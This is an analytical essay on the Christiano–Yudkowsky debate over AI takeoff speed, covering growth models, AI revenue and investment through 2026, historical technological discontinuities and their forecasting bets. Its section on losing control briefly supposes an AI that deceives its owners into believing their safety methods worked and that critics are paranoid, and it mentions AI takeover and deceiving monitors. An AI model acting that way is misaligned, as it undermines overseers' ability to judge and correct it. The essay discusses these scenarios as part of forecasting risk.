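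At the end of their first conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve. He wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, but said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. Only Christiano could collect on the bet, because Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended.

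They also considered Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to take "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast. Christiano thought this was unfair, because he was surprised by big jumps in value but no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed. Yudkowsky also worried about using income as the measure, since competition could keep earnings low however useful the product became.

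Christiano had assumed that anyone who thought a world-ending AI could come from nowhere should also expect highly profitable products to come from nowhere. He said the main thing he learned from the conversation was that Yudkowsky didn't expect this, because Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness would hold the products back. This removed the most convenient common measure of whether an AI was a big deal. Yudkowsky also said that the decisive technology might improve quickly at tasks few people were measuring, without a great jump on existing tests, which made test scores a weaker guide as well.

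Christiano was willing to accept a crux that produced no early disagreement about the evidence, but he argued that Yudkowsky then shouldn't claim that events had confirmed his view. That seems right, because an outcome that two theories both allow supports one over the other only if that theory made it more likely.

In a later exchange, Christiano considered how much they could learn from many small bets. They had found one question on which their odds clearly differed, about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose there were eight independent questions of this kind, each about a surprising event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky 12%. If none of the events happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of

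(0.96 / 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.

If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of

(0.12 / 0.04) × (0.88 / 0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6.

In the first case, a reader who began with even odds would end up at about two to one, which would be worth knowing but wouldn't settle the argument.

AI revenue might provide evidence more gradually. In a forum discussion from around 2023, a defender of gradual takeoff predicted that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. Supporters of the rival view predict less revenue, but rarely say how much less. The gradualist suggested spreading the rival view's probability evenly over the six orders of magnitude between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion would then rule out a third of that probability and should shift the odds towards gradual takeoff by a factor of 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion would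 rule out two thirds, for a total shift of a factor of three.

Someone who expected a fast takeoff objected that this misrepresented their view. They regarded today's systems as a different kind of technology from AGI, so expecting a fast takeoff didn't commit them to any prediction about what those systems would earn. They said that the law of conservation of energy can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium either, and nobody counts that against the law. They added that a billion dollars was always an easy target, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s.

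The objection is good against the even spread, which the gradualist had chosen for the other side, but it doesn't make the belief in a fast takeoff untestable. The gradualist replied that anyone who expects AGI to arrive in a largely untransformed world must also expect earlier systems not to transform it. They may think those systems will become as important as the internet and then level off. In that case, growth from $1 billion to $100 billion is almost no evidence of who is right, and most of the evidence will come when revenue stalls or continues from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

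## Whether world output would surge before the decisive systems arrive

Governments will see a warning in the statistics they already collect if Christiano is right that several years of extraordinary economic growth will come before any AI can take over the world, but not if Yudkowsky is right that growth will look ordinary until the end.

### Adding AI output to human output

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that steady progress in AI could reach the economy late and all at once. Christiano replied with the sum he had also used in his chat with Yudkowsky. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that

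total output = human output + AI output.

Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was 1.01. The economy has therefore almost exactly doubled in those four years, and a little growth in human output takes it over the line. (Christiano's comment says "perfect complements" when it draws the conclusion, but the calculation assumes substitutes.)

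For other growth rates, suppose AI output is *A* and multiplies by *g* each year. The one-year doubling begins when 1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2). The faster AI output grows, the smaller it is when the doubling begins, and the less the economy has grown by then.

| AI output multiplies each year by | Growth of total output in the four years before the first one-year doubling, if human output is flat | The same, if human output grows 3% a year |
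|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.9-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 3 | 1.98-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 4 | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 10 | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |

If human output grows 3% a year, takeoff is "fast" in this model when AI output grows by a factor of more than about 3.2 a year. When he wrote the comment, Christiano thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, which would make takeoff "fast" if the model were complete. He listed several reasons why the model is incomplete.

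### Complementarity and scarce capital

People and AI are complements when they produce more together than they would separately. A programmer with a coding assistant may finish work that neither could finish alone. Christiano called today's complementarity massive. Complementarity makes AI affect world output earlier, because a small amount of AI makes many people more productive.

An invented formula shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that

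total output = human output + AI output + 2√(human output × AI output).

If human output is 100 and AI output is 50, the total is 291 instead of 150. If AI output quadruples every year, which gave a "fast" takeoff under simple addition, the first one-year doubling of the total again begins when AI output reaches 50. Four years earlier, AI output was only 0.2, but the total was already 109. The total therefore grows 2.7-fold in the four years before that doubling begins, so takeoff is "slow". For takeoff to be "fast" under this formula, AI output would have to multiply by more than about 5.6 a year.

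One source of complementarity is that AI can do short tasks before it can do long ones, so people have to plan the work and join the pieces. Christiano put perhaps a 30% chance on this effect alone making takeoff unambiguously "slow". Another commenter on the post thought that complementarity was low enough to ignore, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If a person does a tenth of a job and AI does the rest instantly, the job still takes a tenth of its old time. Firms would then gain far more from removing the person than from improving the AI. The commenter said they would consider a "slow" takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this. Christiano saw plausible arguments that full automation has large advantages, but he expected some complementarity to remain.

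Scarce capital slows AI progress too. AI systems need chips to run, and researchers need many more to test new ideas. Doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, doesn't double their results if they share the same computers, and some will duplicate one another's work. Christiano added that AI had grown quickly partly because investment had, and that investment is harder to multiply once it reaches tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He didn't think any of these obstacles alone would make takeoff "slow", but each raises how fast AI must improve for takeoff to be "fast".

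But Christiano also gave two reasons the change might be more abrupt. First, companies might put half of their AI labour into AI research, where only a tiny minority of people work. AI would then start to speed up its own development when it did the work of millions of people, while billions were still working and its share of world output was negligible. Second, the economic return on adding AI labour is very small today, but he expected it eventually to be at least as good as the return on adding people. The value of AI's work could therefore accelerate shortly before the transformation, even if the technology kept improving at its earlier pace.

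### Weak links

In the invented formula, AI could produce a great deal without any people. Many economists think production is more like a chain in which every link is necessary, and this stronger complementarity delays the boom. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model of this kind around the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even an infinite supply of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarcest tasks, or "weak links", limit it.

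They begin with an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by 2%. About two thirds of national income goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for thinking work that could be done remotely. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by a little under a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3. This one-time gain is about one year's growth during a four-year doubling. But the same automation would raise output by half if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

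Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread from task to task, in research as well as in production. They calibrate the model on American history, using ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task, a step they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of later productivity growth in private business. The gains came mostly from automating new tasks, because the weak links soon limit the gains from improving machines at tasks they already do.

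They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private sector, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If every industry instead automates as the computer industry did, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In this second future, growth passes through intermediate rates before it explodes, as Christiano expects, but the process takes decades.

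Critics object that the model leaves out features specific to AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent recursive self-improvement specific to AI, and it has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The post's own forecast is at least 30% by then, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's model with one by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks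 if task automation advances fast enough.

These objections weaken the case for the dates in the simulations. Jones and Tonetti calibrate on decades when machines could not do most thinking work, so their slower future applies only if AI resembles earlier automation, which is the point in dispute. The weak-links argument is less vulnerable to these objections. AI that can do only part of the economy's work may add surprisingly little to output, however good it is at that part.

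Dangerous abilities may not need the whole chain. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could add a few per cent to output and still help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. So if the economists are right that growth will be modest, growth is a less reliable source of the warning Christiano hopes for. Their case also lends some support to Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary growth, although he reached it by different reasoning. The support is limited because an AI trying to replace people altogether would also face weak links, such as power stations and chip factories that still need human staff.

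Measures of world output can similarly hide progress, because statisticians have to weight very different things by price to add them up. One critic of the four-year criterion imagined AI making half of a fixed basket of goods enormously cheaper while the other half barely changed. Suppose the basket costs $100, split evenly. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the original $100 buys 1.8 baskets. If the first half becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys almost 2. The second case reflects a thousandfold difference in what AI can do and might be an upheaval for the people living through it, but measured output is only about 10% higher than in the first.

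### Regulation and delay

Yudkowsky expects growth to stay ordinary mostly because of institutional barriers. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would gain almost nothing. He thought the same was true of aeroplanes and medical technology, whose costs he considered mainly regulatory, and of houses, which are illegal to build in many of the places where people want them. Even flawless machine translation wouldn't remove most barriers to trade and migration, because they have nothing to do with language.

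He concluded that the modern economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get round the rules. For example, e-gold, an early online currency, was already illegal, so a version that was 10% better would have achieved nothing. Bitcoin succeeded because regulators couldn't easily stop it. He thought an AI company might develop the technology for a true self-driving car and have to wait a few years for approval, and that the same technology would have ended the world by then.

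Christiano answered that AI could help people build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and computers and other data-centre equipment. He remarked that "factories" is one word for a thousand different things. He thought some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes, more precisely than anyone could by deliberately coordinating.

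The open-borders example is weaker than it looks. A country that keeps foreigners out loses income but doesn't usually fall behind its neighbours in military power, whereas one that banned AI-designed factories while a rival's economy grew by 20% a year would face much greater pressure to lift the ban. Christiano also needs only some large economies to permit the boom, since enough growth in a few of them would double world output. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger over short periods, because if regulators give way after five years and the decisive systems arrive after three, the boom would come too late to meet the criterion.

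Even without bad rules, a new technology can take time to raise output. Businesses had to reorganise before they could gain much from the steam engine, the electric motor or the computer, and output can even grow more slowly while firms pay for the change. Christiano expects AI to spread faster than those inventions because AI products take much less time to develop. He thinks companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. The dispute is therefore partly about whether businesses can put AI systems to use faster than developers improve them.

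### Losing control before growth speeds up

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the thing to watch is the *point of no return*, rather than world output. This is when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. An advance in AI could take a different amount of time to speed up growth than to cause this loss of control, and he sees no good reason to expect the two to happen together.

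He describes several ways in which control could go first:

- The skills needed to win at politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up an entire economy.
- The first very capable systems might be expensive. An AI that costs a million dollars a day can't replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might gladly pay for it as an adviser.
- A takeover might simply be quicker than an industrial boom, which requires new products, tests and factories. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
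- Rival governments might keep their best systems secret and off the market.
- AI-written propaganda might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do about AI.

An AI might not need to defeat anyone if it could persuade its owners that their safety methods had worked and that the people calling for more precautions were paranoid. Many respected humans would probably be saying so already.

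Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't clearly pick up until around 1850. If takeoff is like a far faster Industrial Revolution, as Christiano has suggested, by this analogy conquest would come before the surge in world output.

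A good objection to the precedent is that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. Britain's population, which is easier to estimate than its output, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. The world's population grew by less than 0.1% a year before 1500. Someone who watched the most advanced economies instead of the world total would have had some warning. Kokotajlo agreed that those economies are the better gauge and that the case supported him less than he had thought. He kept his modest main conclusion that the loss of control could come years before or after growth accelerates, so neither is a reliable sign of the other.

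Kokotajlo later argued that short timelines imply a "fast" takeoff. He expects superintelligence to double world output in a year or less once it exists. A "slow" takeoff therefore requires weaker systems to spread through the economy and double output first, and they won't have time if superintelligence is only a few years away. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano has also said AGI within ten years would probably mean a "fast" takeoff. Someone confident that growth will surge first can treat today's ordinary growth as evidence that AGI is far off, but Kokotajlo is more confident that AGI is near, so he treats ordinary growth as evidence that the surge won't come first.

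### Output, revenue and investment in late 2026

World output has not surged. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that growth would fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027, as The Straits Times reported in *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). A war in the Middle East had slowed growth by pushing up the price of oil, and growth would have been lower still without strong investment in AI. According to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026), the IMF described the world economy as neither simply slowing nor accelerating, with growth moving towards countries that benefit from demand for AI.

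AI's contribution to growth so far comes largely from people building equipment for it. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports the IMF's warning that money is pouring into chips, data centres and power generation before widespread productivity gains have appeared. It also gives a forecast of 10.7% growth for Taiwan, which supplies the industry. Christiano hoped to see growth like that across the whole world, but in his model it comes from the work AI does, while Taiwan's comes from selling hardware.

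Revenue is a better, though imperfect, measure of that work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn as it prepared to go public. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In the first three quarters of 2026 its revenue was about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion. By November it was running at $81 billion a year, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

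Even the slowest of those quarterly increases, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, would multiply revenue by 4.6 if it continued for a year, which is above the factor of 3.2 that divides "slow" from "fast" in the simple model. But one company can grow by taking customers from others, and revenue can rise faster than the useful work done. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its growth rate could decline.

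World output was $118 trillion in 2025, so $81 billion is only about 0.07% of it. If the whole industry earned five times as much, its share would be about 0.3%. The next table applies the simple model to an economy in which AI output starts at 0.1% of human output and human output grows by 3% a year.

| Year | World growth if AI output triples yearly | If it quadruples | If it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
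| 1 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.4% | 80% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 19% | over 400% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% | |
| 6 | 37% | 142% | |
| 7 | 78% | | |

All three columns begin with growth that a war or a recovery could easily hide. Even in the first column, where takeoff is "slow", growth would look unremarkable to statisticians for about three years. Growth of 3.1% in 2026 therefore does little to distinguish Christiano's forecast from Yudkowsky's. Growth of 8% or 10%, clearly caused by AI, would be much more informative.

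Christiano named revenue levels that would help settle the matter. If AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before it transforms the world, he thinks a "slow" takeoff is very likely. Anthropic's revenue would have to triple five times to reach $20 trillion, which would take until late 2031. Because $20 trillion is about a sixth of current world output, the surge would already be visible by then, so this marker will come too late to be much use as a forecast. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, where it is now, he thinks the answer depends strongly on how one counts the value of speculative investments in AI. Those valuations have grown. He once put the value of AGI as a technology in the low hundreds of billions, while Cyprus Mail reports that some investors value Anthropic alone at about $1.5 trillion. Ordinary output statistics leave out such gains, because a rise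 in a company's share price isn't production.

Investment has come much closer to what Christiano predicted. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that such spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027. Anthropic has made long-term commitments of about $900 billion, mostly for computing. Not all of the four companies' spending is for AI, but AI accounts for its rapid growth.

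Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment would rise rapidly only if there were some way to make huge profits from AI that regulators didn't effectively forbid. A trillion dollars of investment in a single year now looks likely, though revenue is still far below a trillion. The investment should count somewhat against his model, but less than revenue on that scale would, because investors can be wrong. Yudkowsky remarked at the time that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production.

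The evidence on regulation is also mixed. Businesses have built data centres on a vast scale, as Christiano said they could. But AI has earned much of its money from software, and Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a big jump in income, it would be in a lightly regulated field such as programming tools. Neither fact shows what will happen when AI is good enough to transform medicine, transport or construction. If AI earned trillions from those industries while people were still in control, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's argument about bureaucracy.

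Anyone who expects superintelligence to set off a one-year doubling of world output before 2031 should now expect a "fast" takeoff, because little time is left for output to double over four years first, as a "slow" takeoff requires. To double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, output would have to grow by an average of 19% a year. If growth in 2027 is ordinary, as the IMF forecasts, the other three years would have to average about 25%. If growth in 2028 is ordinary too, the last two would have to average about 37%.

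## Whether AI capability has advanced in jumps

World economic growth has so far been too normal to show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right, but researchers can test AI systems long before those systems change the economy. Christiano expects important abilities to improve in many small steps, while Yudkowsky thinks some will arrive suddenly. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that believers in smooth progress had already been surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

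### Jumps in earlier technologies

The history of technology gives a rough idea of how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers expanded until 2020, measures a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrives. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine raises it to 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers call a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is more. They call it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departs from it.

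They examined 38 trends and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them. Sixty-three events caused these jumps, but only ten events caused one that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
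- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures

Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought. But the researchers had chosen trends they suspected contained jumps, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. The researchers found about one such jump per thousand years of each trend's history, which gives a trend a 2% chance of one in any twenty years. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, lists big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and estimates that about four of the 50 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

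Several of the ten jumps were also of little practical use. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but her owners never filled her holds and ran her at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well the product did its job. This supports Christiano's argument that abrupt change is most likely where nobody is trying hard to improve the thing being measured. Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since a government spent heavily to develop a more powerful explosive.

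Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years old. Two trends are too few to settle the question. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

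### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Yudkowsky's best example from AI is AlphaGo, and in the September 2021 conversations published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano tried to work out how big a jump it was. He began by measuring strength in stones, the head start that a weaker Go player needs for an even game. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 the best played at the level of a strong amateur. About four years later, the first version of AlphaGo to beat a professional was four or five stones stronger. Extra computing power explained about one of those stones, so that version was close to the old trend.

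DeepMind's next versions were well ahead of the trend. The best one gained about eight more stones, which put it seven to ten stones ahead, with perhaps three of those due to computing power. Christiano was willing to say it was about five years ahead of the nearest competition.

Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen the unit in hindsight because it made the history look predictable. He said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was already using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points. He then redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's later system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress at the earlier rate,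 made in about five years, which put the system 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for extra computing power, and a little more because systems that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. Overall, he put the lead at about ten years and agreed that this was a lot bigger than five.

AI Impacts sets the threshold for a moderate discontinuity at ten years of progress. Whether AlphaGo crosses it depends on which version we count and how much of the improvement we attribute to hardware. Either way, a well-funded team took over a problem that had received little investment, roughly matched the old trend with its first version, and then got about a decade ahead of it. Christiano accepts that this can happen in neglected fields, and contrasted it with translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, where many people work and he saw only slow, laborious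 progress. The case is still awkward for him, because his first estimate of the jump was half his final one.

Yudkowsky was at least as interested in how surprised people had been. Forecasters with strong track records gave AlphaGo only a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed with them. Christiano said an earlier research paper had made the result quite easy to predict. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said so at the time. Christiano offered to search his old comments but didn't produce such a forecast before the conversation moved on. Surprise is good evidence that people forecast badly but weaker evidence of a jump, because even a steady trend can surprise people who haven't been following it.

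### How a curve can be smooth on one measure and jump on another

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a harder case. Developers usually judge a language model by how well it predicts the next word in text it hasn't seen. Its prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, and GPT-3 was about a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. In an online discussion, the forecaster Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-3 fitted the existing trend on a measure of this error. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with that score, and that people were impressed because it could do many tasks nobody had trained it to do. Yudkowsky agreed with Branwen, and asked what use it was to know that one curve was smooth if nobody knew how it related to the abilities that mattered.

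In September 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether any measure of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would capture the change that people felt. Christiano answered that spending a hundred times as much was itself a big change, and asked to talk about a specific application. Yudkowsky admitted there were very few applications. He compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that can handle only 99% of situations and is therefore almost worthless. GPT-3's versatility had arrived quite suddenly, but neither man thought it had made much difference to the economy yet.

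A steady improvement in an AI's accuracy at each step can produce a sudden improvement in its success at a whole task. This can happen, for example, when a task takes 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the AI's chance of a mistake at each step halves every year.

| Year | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
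| 3 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 73% |

While a researcher who measures single steps sees the same improvement every year, a customer who only cares about finished tasks sees a useless product for two years and a fairly good one two years later. Even so, the useful gains are spread over several years. The customer would see a change within weeks only if mistakes became rarer much faster or developers waited a long time between releases.

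In a real example from aviation, the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when aeroplanes could first fly that far, although their speed had been improving gradually for years. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner of 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners.

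The intercontinental missile brought a similar jump in 1957. A missile with no power for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this. A similar jump in AI would be harder to predict because, although people can follow many smooth curves, they don't know what level a system has to reach before it can, say, take over the whole of AI research.

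Whether something counts as a jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven jumps of ten years or more if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Christiano expects AI progress to be hyperbolic, so he could see a sharp acceleration as expected, while someone who had extended an exponential trend would call it a discontinuity.

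The dispute over "discontinuity" is therefore partly verbal too. We can apply Chalmers's test by replacing the word with a measure, its earlier trend and the number of years by which a development was ahead of that trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Two people could accept both findings and still argue about whether the atomic bomb was a discontinuity. Yudkowsky made this point sarcastically, saying that some graph could surely make the bomb look like business as usual.

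The remaining disagreement is about which measure matters. Energy per kilogram of explosive mattered in 1945 because it allowed one aeroplane to destroy a city. For AI, the relevant measure might be how much research a system can do alone or how well it can deceive the people who monitor it. Christiano and Yudkowsky really disagree about whether abilities like these will jump, and smooth progress on some other measure doesn't settle the question.

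The phrase "big change" caused a similar problem. Yudkowsky expected AI to need a major new design, so Christiano listed several possible changes and asked him to rate them. Yudkowsky called enough of them large that Christiano thought such changes were already happening more than once a year. Christiano then suggested it would be better to ask whether a new design merely kept progress on its old trend or made models radically better. He believed the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, was only about three times as efficient as a well-tuned version of the design it replaced. Yudkowsky was sceptical of that figure but hadn't examined it. If the figure is right, one of the most important ideas in recent AI produced only a modest jump when it was introduced.

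### How the 2021 predictions turned out

In his published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano forecast that Codex's value would start below $10 million a year and double annually. At that rate, $10 million in 2022 would have become $80 million in 2025. In November 2025 the maker of the coding assistant Cursor announced that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, and Anthropic's Claude Code reached the same level that month. Those two products alone were earning about 25 times the $80 million. The comparison is loose, because Christiano was forecasting the value of one product rather than the revenue of two others, but he clearly underestimated how fast AI programming would grow.

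Yudkowsky had offered to bet against this forecast and would have won. But the growth doesn't look much like the sudden arrival of a finished technology. Going from $10 million to $2 billion in three years requires income to grow almost sixfold each year, which is very fast but gives plenty of warning. Christiano also predicted that poor coding assistants would give way to slightly better ones until they made programming much faster, and this describes the period well.

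His prediction about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was clearly wrong. He thought Nvidia was selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make, that Google was catching up, and that competition would eliminate the margin. He therefore expected Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI, and suggested comparing it with the chip manufacturer TSMC. He admitted that he had already lost a similar bet over the previous year. When he made the prediction, both companies were worth between $500 billion and $650 billion. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company to reach $5 trillion, while TSMC was worth about $1.5 trillion.

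Yudkowsky made no prediction about Nvidia, so the result doesn't count in his favor. It does weaken one of Christiano's supporting assumptions, that rivals soon catch up with a leader once there is a lot of money to be made. It is weak evidence for or against jumps, because a company can keep a lead for years while its products improve steadily.

Yudkowsky probably missed a chance to win another bet. Cotra asked him whether he would bet that AI would improve faster than Christiano expected on MATH, a collection of competition problems. He declined because he thought some trends would break upwards but couldn't say which. According to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, progress on MATH over the following year was far faster than professional forecasters had predicted. This supports his general view that people underestimate AI, but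 it doesn't show that the technology jumped, since the forecasters could have underestimated a steady trend.

### The olympiad bet

The only question on which the two men ever recorded clearly different odds was also about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the best school students in the world attempt six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano set out what each of them had predicted in November 2021:

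- An AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under contest time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.
- An AI would be able to solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. Christiano gave this less than 4%, and Yudkowsky made no separate prediction. "Hardest" usually meant the sixth problem, with exceptions for certain combinations of subjects.

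Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's forecast would have been twice as good as Christiano's (16% against 8%), which is one bit of evidence. If none did, Christiano's would have been better by a factor of only about 1.1 (92% against 84%).

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the result. The AI had to solve enough problems to earn gold, with no partial credit, and had four and a half hours for each day's problems. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer could check. It could try many approaches but had to choose one final answer, and its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems.

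OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", which Christiano confirmed, so Yudkowsky won. Both systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was more accurate.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. By "hard takeoff" he presumably meant a takeoff that fails the four-year criterion, an outcome to which he gave the same 30% elsewhere. He thought a win would suggest that progress depends more on how much engineering effort people decide to make than on slow growth in model size.

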